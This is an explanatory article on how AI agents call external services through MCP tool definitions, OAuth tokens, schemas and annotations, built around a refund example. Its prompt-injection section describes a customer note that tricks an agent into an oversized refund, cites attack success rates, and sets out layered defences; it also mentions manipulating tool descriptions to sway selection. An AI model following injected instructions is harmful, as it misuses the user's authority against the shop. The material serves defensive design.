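# Tool definitions and authentication for AI agents that call external services

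## How an AI agent calls an external service

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses successive actions to reach a goal that a person has set. Many of these actions use tools to work with outside services, such as looking up a calendar, changing a customer record or refunding a payment. A tool is an operation that a developer makes available to the model through a tool definition, a machine-readable record of the tool's name, purpose and accepted arguments. This definition shapes the requests the model makes. The outside service uses the credentials sent with each request to establish who is making it (authentication) and decide what that party may do (authorisation).

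### The parties to a call

Suppose Dana, a support employee at an online shop, asks an agent to refund 40 dollars on order 1042. The agent is an application with a language model inside it, and the client is the part of the application that sends the agent's calls and keeps its credentials. The client calls the shop's tool server, the program that publishes the refund tool and carries it out. The tool server then calls a payment service, which returns the money to the customer. The shop also runs an authorisation server, which signs Dana in and issues credentials to programs that act for her. The tool's schema, a formal statement of which arguments are well formed, allows refunds of up to 500 dollars, but Dana's own limit is 200 dollars.

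A client and a tool server need a common message format, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely adopted one. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it at Anthropic, which released it as an open standard in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* says it was meant to replace the separate connector that developers had to write for every data source. An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client connects an AI application to one server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the whole application the host and gives it one client per server. According to Google Cloud's *MCP server overview*, a local server typically runs on the user's own machine and exchanges messages through the standard input and output streams, while a remote server runs on the service's infrastructure behind an HTTP address. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot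 had all adopted the protocol by December 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). That foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, took over MCP on 9 December 2025. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public servers and said the project's governance model would not change. The current revision of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026.

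### From Dana's request to the payment service

The language model only "emits a structured request", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, and other software runs the operation and returns the result. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division of work. For a few tools, such as web search, that software runs on the model vendor's machines, but for a tool like the shop's refund, the application's own code must run the operation.

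The steps below assume that Dana has already signed in and approved the connection, so the client holds an access token for the tool server.

1. The client asks the tool server for its list of tools and sends the access token with the request. The server returns the definitions, among them one for `refund_order`. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), it may leave out tools that the caller's permissions do not cover. The client places the definitions in the model's input.

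2. Dana types her request, and the client adds it to the same input. The model now has her sentence and the tool definitions to work from. It has no token and none of the tool server's code.

3. The model produces a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments:

```json
{"name": "refund_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "1042", "amount": 40}}
```

4. The client reads this proposal. It can check the arguments, show them to Dana or discard the call. If it goes ahead, it sends the call to the tool server as an HTTP request with the access token in a header. MCP requires the token on every such request.

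5. The tool server validates the token and the arguments, then makes a request of its own to the payment service. For this it uses a second credential, one that the payment service accepts from the shop. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) forbids the server to pass the client's token along.

6. The payment service checks the shop's credential, makes the refund and returns a confirmation. The tool server reports the result to the client, and the client adds it to the model's input. The model then either proposes another call, which sends the process back to step 3, or writes a reply to Dana.

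Until step 4 the tool server has received no request for a refund. If the model writes "I have refunded the order" without proposing a call, no refund is made. A proposal with the wrong amount leads to a wrong refund only if the client sends it and the services behind the client accept it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) take the point where a proposed call becomes an action as their unit of analysis. They argue that software should authorise each action separately, because a broad credential granted at the outset contains too little information about any one action.

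### Tokens, scopes and the limits of a valid credential

Dana could in principle give the agent her password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists what goes wrong with that arrangement. The program has to store the password, it gains far more access than it needs, and Dana can shut it out only by changing the password, which shuts out every other program that uses it. OAuth is the standard by which a user lets a program use an account without handing over the password. It distinguishes four roles, and the refund fills all of them:

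- The resource owner is the party able to grant access, here Dana, who can let a program use the refund rights of her staff account.
- The client is the application that makes requests on her behalf, here the agent's client.
- The resource server hosts what the client wants to reach and accepts tokens for it, here the shop's tool server.
- The authorisation server identifies Dana, obtains her consent and issues the token.

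Three more terms describe the credential itself:

- An access token is a string, usually short-lived, that the client presents with each request in place of Dana's password.
- A scope is a named permission that the token carries, here `refunds:write`.
- The audience is the service for which the authorisation server issued the token, here the tool server, so the payment service should reject it.

Each role applies only to a particular request. When the tool server calls the payment service, it is the client and uses a credential for a different audience. MCP makes authorisation optional, so not every connection uses OAuth. A local server that communicates over standard input and output is supposed to take its credentials from the environment, the settings under which the program starts. The credentials set there then determine what the agent can do.

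The scope `refunds:write` isn't limited to order 1042 or to 40 dollars. If the token is the only check, a token that permits Dana's refund also permits a refund of 450 dollars on another order. More generally, Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack sufficient delegated authority for a specific request. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) adds that OAuth records the user's consent once, when she grants access, and that the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways she never anticipated.

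### Prompt injection

Some of those unforeseen actions are mistakes, such as a model writing 400 instead of 40, while others are caused deliberately by someone else. Suppose the agent looks up order 1042 before refunding it, and the order record includes a note from the customer. The note enters the model's input alongside Dana's request. If the note contains an instruction to refund 450 dollars, the model may follow it. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user.

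The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that the comparison is misleading. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by guaranteeing that the database never interprets a user's text as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far, whether that text is an instruction or data. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to give priority to genuine instructions or by marking outside material as data. But David C thinks the weakness may never go away entirely, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

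A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. The customer who wrote the note has no right to issue refunds, but the agent's client holds a token for refunds, and the note lets the customer use it. Every check on that token succeeds because it is genuine and current and has the right audience and scope. Surapani and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection as a way around authorisation, not only as a flaw in the model.

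The measured success rate of such attacks varies considerably with the test set-up. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a 2026 paper on a public competition, describes over 271,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent depending on the model. The attackers had the unusual advantage of seeing the full conversation, but the organisers counted an attack only if the agent both took the harmful action and met criteria for concealing it. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), 19.6 per cent of attacks compromised the agent according to a language model acting as judge, and 15.4 per cent according to a rule-based check. Success also varied with where the instructions were planted in *LivePI* (2026), where those in a group chat succeeded against every model tested, while those in emails worked between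 2 and 20 per cent of the time.

These rates measure different things, and none of them predicts what would happen at Dana's shop. Even the lowest, 0.5 per cent, is uncomfortable, because an attacker would succeed about once in 200 attempts and a customer can write many notes. A more capable model would not necessarily fix this. The competition's organisers found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training method than on its capability.

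### Four places for a limit

David C's advice follows from this. Designers should rely mainly on deterministic safeguards outside the model, ones that constrain what the system can do whatever text reaches it. In the refund example a limit on the amount can sit in the text the model reads, in the tool's schema, in a policy check or at the payment service. Say that the customer paid 120 dollars for order 1042, and that the model, mistaken or deceived, proposes a refund larger than the 40 dollars Dana asked for. Taken one at a time, the limits have these effects:

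| Where the limit sits | 900 dollars | 450 dollars | 150 dollars | 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads: "refund at most 200 dollars" | May fail to stop it | May fail to stop it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Schema: maximum of 500 dollars | Stops it | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Policy check: Dana's limit of 200 dollars | Stops it | Stops it | Allows it | Allows it |
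| Payment service: no more than the customer paid | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Allows it |

A sentence limiting refunds in the tool's description or the application's standing instructions makes an oversized refund less likely, so it is worth including. It does not guarantee compliance, because the model also reads the customer's note and may follow conflicting text there. Annotations, which label a tool as read-only or destructive, for example, give no guarantee either, because they describe what the tool does without enforcing it.

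Software can check a call against a schema mechanically, so the 900-dollar refund fails regardless of what led the model to propose it. OpenAI's strict mode makes the model's calls conform to the schema; without it, conformity is only best effort. The Model Context Protocol requires the tool server to validate all inputs. The server's check is more dependable because it also covers calls from a faulty client or from another program that has obtained a token. But the 500-dollar maximum is the same for every employee, so it doesn't reflect Dana's own limit.

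In a policy check, ordinary software outside the model decides whether a particular call may run. It can use facts that the call does not contain, such as the user's identity, her refund limit and how much she has already refunded that day. The check can reliably stop a deceived model only if every call to the refund code passes through it and the facts it uses come from a source the model cannot write to. If the tool accepted Dana's limit as an argument, injected text could raise the limit along with the amount.

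The payment service is the last program that can refuse the refund, and its own rules apply even if the client and the tool server have both failed. It can enforce only the limits it has the information to check. It has a record of the original payment, so it can refuse to return more than 120 dollars. However, it receives the shop's credential, so it cannot apply Dana's limit unless the tool server also passes on who asked for the refund.

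The schema, the policy check and the service's rule each limit the damage when the model is wrong, but all three still allow a mistaken refund of 100 dollars. To catch that mistake, either a narrower rule must check the call against Dana's request, or Dana must check the amount herself before the client sends the call.

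## Writing a tool definition that both the model and the software can use

The language model uses a tool definition to decide whether to call the tool and what arguments to pass. Ordinary software uses the same definition to reject malformed calls. The software needs only the form of the data, such as `amount` being a number no greater than 500. The model also needs to know that the number is in dollars, that the money goes back to the customer's card, and that nobody can reverse the payment. A definition is semantic to the extent that it states what a tool means and does as well as the form of its data.

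### From semantic web services to MCP

Web developers had this problem long before language models called tools. WSDL, a description format for web services, listed the messages a service accepted and their types. *Bringing Semantics to Web Services*, a paper by the designers of a richer format called OWL-S, uses Amazon's WSDL description as its example. That description typed every input and output as a string, so programmers needed tutorials and sample code to use the service, and no software agent could use it without human help. A 2005 submission to the W3C, the web's main standards body, said more generally that a WSDL description shows the syntax of inputs and outputs, but not what they mean or "what changes to the environment the service makes".

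*OWL-S* (Martin, Burstein and colleagues, 2004) proposed describing a service by its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. Preconditions are what must be true before the service can run, and effects are what it changes in the world. In the paper's example of a service that sells goods, the inputs are a credit card number and expiry date, the output is a receipt, the precondition is a valid card, and the effect is a charge to the card. OWL-S expressed preconditions and effects as logical formulas so that an agent could infer whether it could use a service and which services to combine.

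OpenAPI has the more modest aim of describing an HTTP interface so that people and computers can understand a service without its source code, according to the OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.1*. It has no formulas for preconditions and effects, but its security schemes state what credential a caller must present and where, such as an API key in a particular header. A provider declares a scheme once and applies it to the whole interface or to a single operation, as the OpenAPI Initiative's *Describing API Security* explains.

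Function calling, the interface through which model vendors let developers offer tools to a model, reduced the description to a name, some plain-language text and a schema for the arguments. MCP builds on the same three parts. Most of what OWL-S expressed in logic is now prose:

| Element | In the refund | Where an MCP tool definition puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Order number and amount | Input schema |
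| Outputs | Refund number and status | Output schema, which is optional |
| Preconditions | The customer has paid, and the shop has not already returned the money | Prose in the description |
| Effects | Money goes back to the card | Prose, with optional annotations |
| Credentials | A token with the scope `refunds:write` | Nowhere: the client sends them separately with each request |

Some developers want to put authentication details back into the tool definition. The format in mcp-use's *Interface ToolDefinition*, part of a third-party library for building MCP servers, has a `securitySchemes` field much like OpenAPI's.

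The software agents of 2004 could make little use of prose, but a language model can usually work from it, and a sentence is far easier to write than a formula. However, no validator can test a precondition that exists only as a sentence. Formal notation also had limits. Martin and colleagues acknowledged that a service could be advertised as a travel agent but described in detail as a bookseller, and both descriptions would still be valid OWL-S.

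### The fields of an MCP tool

In the July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol gives a tool these fields:

- `name` identifies the tool. It should have at most 128 characters, without spaces, and be unique within its server. Two servers may both offer a tool called `search`, so a client that combines them should add a prefix to tell them apart.
- `title` is an optional name for display to people.
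- `description` explains in plain language what the tool does.
- `icons` are optional images for the user interface.
- `inputSchema` states which arguments are well formed.
- `outputSchema` is optional and states the form of the result. A server that supplies one must return structured results that match it, and the client should check that they do.
- `annotations` are optional labels for the tool's behaviour, which a client must not trust unless it trusts the server.

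A tool definition can satisfy the protocol and still give the model very little information. The schema for the June 2025 revision, reproduced on Docs.rs, a documentation site for Rust software, required only a name and an input schema. The description was optional, and the schema compared it to a "hint" for the model.

Both schemas are written in JSON Schema, a language for stating rules about structured data. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) makes the 2020-12 version the default and requires every client and server to support it. Since July 2026, tool schemas may use any keyword from that version, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. A developer can therefore write conditional rules, such as requiring a written note whenever the reason for a refund is "other".

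Richer schemas also give a hostile server more to exploit. A schema can refer to a part stored at a web address, and software that fetched it automatically could contact machines inside the company's network. MCP forbids automatic fetching partly for this reason. It also advises limiting a schema's depth or the time spent checking it, because a deliberately complex schema could tie up the validator.

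### From a vague draft to a full definition

Dana's call in the previous section used a tool named `refund_order`. Suppose that its definition is the developer's first draft:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refunds an order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "maximum": 500 }
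    }
  }
}
```

This is a valid MCP tool, and no worse than many published ones. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes the full description of PayPal's `create_invoice` tool: "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

The name `refund_order` suggests that the tool returns the full price of an order, but Dana wants to return only 40 dollars of it. `issue_refund` is a better name because it doesn't suggest a full refund. The description should then tell the model when to use the tool and when to use a similar one instead. If the shop also has a `cancel_order` tool for goods that have not shipped, "refunds an order" is too vague because it describes both tools.

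The developer next clarifies the units. An `amount` of 40 could mean dollars or cents, so the developer renames it `amount_usd` and adds a sentence of explanation. Hasan and colleagues give a similar example from a stock-price tool. The tool's description included an instruction to use "start and end" but didn't define those arguments or their date format, so the model defaulted to a broad time period and fetched years of prices to answer a question about one month. With `start_date` and `end_date`, each in the form yyyy-mm-dd, the model requested only the dates it needed.

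Dollars have a small advantage over cents here. If the model mistakenly sends 4000 for 40 dollars, the number exceeds the maximum and the call fails. Using whole cents would let the schema rule out fractions of a cent. It would also let the client copy the amount into an HTTP header, where a gateway could inspect it without opening the message, because MCP allows such copying for integers, strings and true-or-false values, but not for the schema type `number`.

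The draft sets a maximum of 500 but no minimum, so it allows zero and minus 40, and carelessly written payment code might treat a negative refund as a charge. The draft doesn't mark any argument as required, so a call without an amount passes. Extra arguments also pass, because JSON Schema permits them unless the developer sets `additionalProperties` to false. If the shop's accounts depend on the refund reason, a short list of permitted reasons is safer than free text.

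Error messages also need careful design, because the model will read some of them. MCP separates protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, from tool execution errors, such as a value out of range or a failure at the payment service. The client should pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct the call. A message such as "Amount 700 is above the 500-dollar maximum. Tell the user; do not split the refund" identifies the problem and discourages the model from getting around the limit with smaller refunds, while "Invalid input" doesn't identify what to correct.

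Finally, the definition must state how long any stored information lasts. Before July 2026, an MCP server could give the client a session identifier, which the client repeated on every later request. Model Context Protocol (2026) illustrates the change with a search call that is now a single self-contained request, which any copy of the server can handle. To connect one call with the next, a server must return an explicit identifier, called a handle, and accept it as an argument in later calls.

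A refund needs such a handle because the client may lose the connection before the result arrives. It then has to repeat the call as a new request, and the protocol doesn't show the server whether Dana wants one refund or two. So the shop's `get_order` tool returns a `refund_key` with the order details. The key works for one refund, and a repeated call with the same key returns the first result without paying again. MCP recommends stating a handle's lifetime in the description of the tool that creates it, and returning an error that identifies an expired handle so that the model can fetch a new one. Where callers sign in, the server must still check their permission on every call, because having a handle doesn't establish what they are allowed to do.

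With these changes, the definition reads:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "title": "Issue a refund",
  "description": "Returns money to the card that paid for an order. Use it when the user asks for a refund and gives an amount. For an order that has not shipped, use cancel_order instead. Call get_order first and copy its refund_key, which expires after 30 minutes and works for one refund. Repeating a call with the same key does not pay twice. Nobody can reverse a refund. If a call fails because of a limit, tell the user and do not split the amount.",
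  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^[0-9]{4,8}$",
        "description": "The order number, for example 1042."
      },
      "amount_usd": {
        "type": "number",
        "exclusiveMinimum": 0,
        "maximum": 500,
        "description": "Amount to return in US dollars, not cents."
      },
      "reason": {
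        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["damaged", "late", "not_received", "other"]
      },
      "refund_key": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The key that get_order returned for this order."
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_usd", "reason", "refund_key"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
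      "refund_id": { "type": "string" },
      "status": { "type": "string", "enum": ["completed", "pending"] },
      "refunded_usd": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["refund_id", "status", "refunded_usd"]
  }
}
```

The output schema also matters to Dana, because a separate `pending` status makes the model less likely to wrongly tell her that the customer already has the money.

### What a schema can and cannot check

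Dana wants 40 dollars returned on order 1042. Here is how the input schema treats some mistaken calls, assuming that every other argument is in order:

| Mistake in the call | Schema check |
|---|---|
| 700 dollars | Rejects it: above the maximum |
| "forty" in place of a number | Rejects it: wrong type |
| No reason | Rejects it: an argument is missing |
| An additional argument, `limit_override` | Rejects it: the schema allows no extra arguments |
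| 400 dollars | Accepts it |
| 40 dollars on order 1024 | Accepts it |

Order 1024 exists and its number has the right form, so checking the call against the schema won't catch the error, but the server's own code might. If the model called `get_order` for 1042 and then transposed two digits, the key belongs to a different order and the server can reject the call. But if the model looked up 1024 in the first place, the key and the order number match, and the refund goes to the wrong customer.

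A schema also checks each call separately, so it rejects one refund of 700 dollars but accepts two of 350. The sentence in the description about splitting refunds makes the model less likely to split one, but only a program that keeps a record of earlier refunds can prevent it.

Developers can apply a schema at two points, which are easy to confuse. Some model vendors constrain generation by ruling out any next token that would break the schema as the model writes its arguments. Validation happens later, when a program checks the finished arguments. Both the client and the server can do this, according to Model Context Protocol's *Package io.modelcontextprotocol.spec*, the reference for the protocol's Java library. Model Context Protocol also warns against confusing "structured outputs", which usually means constrained generation, with the protocol's `structuredContent` field, which holds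 results that the server has produced.

Constrained generation reduces failed calls, but the server still has to check each call, partly because a vendor may support only some of the schema's keywords. The constraint can also hide a problem. Suppose Dana asks for a 700-dollar refund, which is over the limit, and the vendor enforces the maximum during generation. The model has to write a different number, perhaps 500 or 70, and the server receives a well-formed request for a refund that Dana did not ask for. Without the constraint, the model could have written 700, and the server would have returned an error stating the limit.

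### How good published descriptions are

Tool descriptions therefore matter a great deal, and two studies from February 2026 found widespread faults in them. Hasan and colleagues examined 856 tools from 103 MCP servers, collected by August 2025. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six components: purpose, guidance on use, limitations, explanation of parameters, length and examples. An average below 3 on any component counted as a defect, or "smell".

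By this measure, 97.1 per cent of the descriptions had at least one defect. Limitations were missing or inadequate in 89.8 per cent, guidance on when and how to use the tool in 89.3 per cent, and explanations of parameters in 84.3 per cent. Descriptions from companies such as GitHub and PayPal were not significantly better than those from volunteers. The 97.1 per cent is partly the result of a demanding standard, which counted a description without good examples as defective even though the same study later found that removing examples did no significant harm. That standard less easily explains why 56 per cent of descriptions failed to make the tool's purpose clear.

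Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, studied a larger collection of 10,831 servers, gathered in March 2025. They had a language model compare descriptions with the code behind them to look for false statements as well as missing information. They report 3,449 cases in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, 3,093 in which it omitted what the tool returns, and 773 in which it omitted side effects. In a refund tool, a misdescribed parameter or an omitted side effect could cost money. The most common defect was a repeated tool name, with 7,894 cases, but this is less serious than the number suggests because a client can add prefixes to tell the tools apart.

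Wang and colleagues also tested whether better descriptions change which server a model chooses. They took ten groups of five real servers with equivalent functions and rewrote the descriptions of one server in each group. Over 1,000 requests, GPT-4o mini chose the rewritten server 72 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. In a separate test, a clear statement of what the tool does and when to use it had the largest effect on selection, and conciseness had the smallest.

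*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some edits to a tool's description drastically increase its use. A developer can exploit this to promote an inferior or harmful tool, so selection rates alone are weak evidence of a tool's quality.

Hasan and colleagues tested whether fuller tool descriptions help agents finish their tasks. They used a language model and records of real calls to write new descriptions for the tools in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks, and tried them with four models. The median gain in success rate was 5.85 percentage points, and GPT-4.1 improved most, from 18.2 to 29.4 per cent. Success rose in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and subject area and fell in 4, including web searching with GLM-4.5, where it dropped from 27.3 to 18.2 per cent.

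The fuller descriptions also raised the median number of steps per task by 67.46 per cent. Each step is another call to the model, with the longer descriptions in its input. Only the smallest model took fewer steps, and it had received a shortened version of the new descriptions because its input space was limited.

The evidence for the gain is not especially strong. For three of the four models, the study compared its own runs with success rates published earlier by the benchmark's creators, so other differences between the runs may have contributed to the gain. All four models are also well behind the best available in late 2026, and the best models may need less explanation or use it better.

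Longer descriptions did not always work better. On financial tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 67.5 per cent of the time when the description contained only the purpose and guidance on use, compared with 57.5 per cent for the full version. The guidance for the stock-price tool included a precise, useful instruction to set the end date one day late, while its section on limitations contained a vague remark about a contradiction. On location tasks, though, the full version did best. The shop would do well to start with the purpose, the conditions for use and the important limits, then test the description on typical refund requests with its own model and remove any sentence that doesn't affect the results.

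### Instructions for a sequence of calls

Even a good definition covers only one tool, and Dana's refund takes at least two: `get_order` and then `issue_refund`. The sentence "Call get_order first" is manageable in a description, but a returns policy with several branches is not. Rosenberg and White (2025), in *Normalized API for AI Agents Calling Tools (N-ACT)*, propose to put such material in an operating procedure. This is a document, written by a person who knows the job, that tells the agent which tools to call, in what order, and what to do with each result. Their example is a pharmacy agent that must authenticate a customer before it looks up prescriptions, then reports their status and offers to send a confirmation. A procedure for the shop might read:

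1. Ask for the order number if the user has not given one, and call `get_order`.
2. If the order has not shipped, offer to cancel it and stop here.
3. Tell the user how much the customer paid and how much the shop has already refunded.
4. Call `issue_refund` with the amount the user gave. If the status is `pending`, explain that the money has not yet arrived.

OWL-S specified the order of calls formally, through composite processes that combined services using constructs such as Sequence and If-Then-Else. Rosenberg and White leave the order to natural language, but they want each tool to be as simple as possible. They allow only strings, integers, true-or-false values or choices from a list as inputs, and they prefer several tools with few inputs to one with many optional inputs. MCP, by contrast, now allows conditional rules in its schemas.

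They also recommend "tool sculpting", which means putting a layer of ordinary software over an existing interface so that the model supplies only what the user would naturally say. The US National Weather Service, for example, provides forecasts for squares of a grid. A sculpted tool accepts a city name and converts it to coordinates, so the model can't get them wrong. At the shop, `issue_refund` can likewise find the original payment from the order number instead of asking the model for a payment identifier.

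A procedure that depends on tools can break when their definitions change. N-ACT therefore locks each version of a definition. A new version may add outputs or optional inputs but must remain compatible with the old one. The agent's designer decides when to upgrade, and can also store the definitions and adjust their wording without waiting for the service's owner.

N-ACT is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expired on 22 April 2026. Its comparison with MCP is partly out of date because it criticises MCP for relying on sessions, which MCP's July 2026 revision removed. Rosenberg and White argue that procedures and simpler tools reduce mistaken calls, but they report no measurements. The studies of tool descriptions provide some indirect support. They found that guidance on use was among the parts that helped most, but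 they tested guidance for single tools, not whole procedures.

The model may misread or ignore an operating procedure, so the software needs to enforce any step that must come first. For example, the server refuses a refund call without a valid `refund_key`, which the model can get only by calling `get_order` first.

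## Labelling what a tool can do, and how far labels restrain an agent

The description of `issue_refund` includes the sentence "Nobody can reverse a refund." A language model can take that sentence into account, but the client is ordinary software and needs the same information in a form it can test. MCP has provided this through tool annotations, or labels, since its revision of 26 March 2025. A label may change how the client handles a call and, if the client shows it to the model, which tool the model chooses.

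### The four hints

Four annotations describe behaviour, and each is either true or false. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, an article on Model Context Protocol's blog, match each one with a decision that a client can make:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a client can do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation |
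| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite, not only add | true | Warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | true | Check the result for untrusted text |

`destructiveHint` matters only for a tool that is not read-only. `openWorldHint` still matters after the call, because the result may contain text from a stranger.

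The defaults are deliberately pessimistic. A client should assume that a tool with no annotations makes destructive changes, is unsafe to call repeatedly and reaches the outside world. A client that follows these defaults therefore changes its behaviour only when a label is reassuring, and dishonest developers have the most reason to falsify reassuring labels.

### Labels for the refund tool

For `issue_refund`, the shop's developer could add:

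```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": true,
  "idempotentHint": true,
  "openWorldHint": true
}
```

The first value is easy to set because the tool moves money. The second is debatable because the hint distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones. A refund adds an entry to the shop's accounts without deleting anything, but nobody can undo it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how MCP software handles dangerous calls, counts a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly move money. The second value should be true because the client uses it to decide whether to warn Dana.

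`idempotentHint` is true only because of the `refund_key`. Without that key, a repeated call would pay the customer another 40 dollars. The hint covers only repeats with the same key, so if the connection fails and the model calls `get_order` again, it may receive a new key and issue a second refund.

`openWorldHint` is true because the payment service and the customer's bank are outside the shop. A developer could also justify setting it to false, since the result contains only a refund number, a status and an amount, which leaves little room for text written by a stranger.

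The lookup tool, `get_order`, changes nothing about the order, so `readOnlyHint` is true and a client may run it without asking. But its result includes the customer's note, which may contain a prompt injection. The developer should therefore set `openWorldHint` to true, even though the order database is closed to outsiders. WebMCP, a counterpart of MCP for tools in web pages, has a more precise label. Puppeteer's *WebMCPAnnotation interface* lists an `untrustedContent` hint for tools whose output may include text from users or third parties.

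### The dispute over untrusted hints

Hints are useful only if clients have reason to trust them, and the protocol's designers disagreed about this from the start. Hungerford and colleagues recount that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, thought the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but asked what a client could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer, who wrote the proposal, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title.

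As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint, requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference for the protocol's C# library, comes closer to Hosmer's position, stating that clients should never decide whether to use a tool based on annotations from an untrusted server.

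The compromise leaves clients to decide which servers to trust. The shop runs its own tool server, so a client that the shop has configured can reasonably rely on the labels for `issue_refund`. If Dana then adds a parcel-tracking server she found online, the client has no comparable reason to trust its tool's read-only label and skip the confirmation. But according to Hungerford and colleagues, most clients treat any installed server as trusted, so they would give both servers' labels the same weight.

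### A hint or a contract

Hungerford and colleagues suggest five questions for judging any new annotation. Would it change what a client does? Is it useful even from an untrusted server? Could it go in `_meta`, a field where developers can put their own data without changing the protocol? Does it help a client reason about tools in combination? Is it a hint or a contract?

A good hint helps inform a decision even if some servers get it wrong. If an annotation is valuable only when it is true, its proposer wants a contract, which enforces a decision and belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the running software.

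Not all the existing hints pass this test easily. A false `readOnlyHint` can lead a client to run a harmful call without asking. A false `idempotentHint` can cost money. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives an example in which a payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives, so the software sends the payment again and pays the invoice twice. The hint marks a call as safe to repeat, but it doesn't supply a key the server could use to recognise the repeat. At the shop, the guarantee against duplicate refunds comes from how the server handles `refund_key`, and `idempotentHint` only advertises that guarantee.

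Trofimov and Novikov also describe the opposite mistake. The software issues a refund as a precaution, without confirming whether the payment succeeded, and returns money that the customer never paid. None of the four hints can indicate whether a refund tool guards against this, so the shop's server must confirm the original payment before it returns any money.

### How widely developers and clients use the hints

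Many published tools have no labels. In July 2026 Trofimov and Novikov collected definitions of 98,291 tools from the responding remote servers in MCP's official registry. Of these tools, 74.0 per cent had at least one of the four hints, but one publisher supplied 45 per cent of the collection and set all four hints on every tool. Among the other publishers' tools, 52.8 per cent had at least one hint.

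Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers designed to run on a user's own machine. The 195 that worked offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8 per cent had no annotations. Among the servers with any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. A missing annotation therefore more likely reflects how the developer built the whole server than a judgement about one tool.

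Even an accurate warning usually has no effect on the client. Yao and colleagues traced the code of 41 open-source applications and development kits that use MCP. In 39 of them, a destructive hint made no difference to an ordinary call, because they either asked the user anyway or ignored the hint. Codex CLI, a coding agent, was the only one that used annotations to decide whether to ask. By default, it skips approval only for tools labelled either read-only and not destructive, or non-destructive and closed-world. It would therefore ask Dana before running `issue_refund`. VS Code, a code editor, ignores the destructive hint but skips its prompt for tools labelled read-only.

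### Proposals for richer labels

The four hints leave out much that might matter to a client, such as whether a result contains personal data. By March 2026 contributors had filed five proposals for new annotations or closely related features. The most ambitious, on trust and sensitivity, came from contributors at GitHub and OpenAI who had found gaps while running MCP in production. kapil8811 submitted an experimental Python library for it in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. The library lets a server declare what kind of sensitive data a tool handles, where its inputs and outputs go, and how severe its outcome is. For example, a server could label `get_order` as returning personal and financial details.

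Another proposal, tool resolution, would let a client ask for the labels of a particular call before making it. The server could then label a $500 refund as more serious than a $5 refund. Today's annotations must cover the tool's worst case.

None of these proposals had become part of the protocol by late November 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, set up an interest group to consider them together, led by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. The group can make recommendations but cannot change the specification. The charter listed four proposals as drafts, including one on trust and sensitivity and one on tool resolution. A draft has a sponsor and is under informal review, according to Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*.

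The hint-or-contract test applies to these labels too. A label for sensitive data is useful if it prompts a client or policy engine to take extra care, but dangerous if the client treats unlabelled data as harmless.

### Whether models choose the less powerful tool

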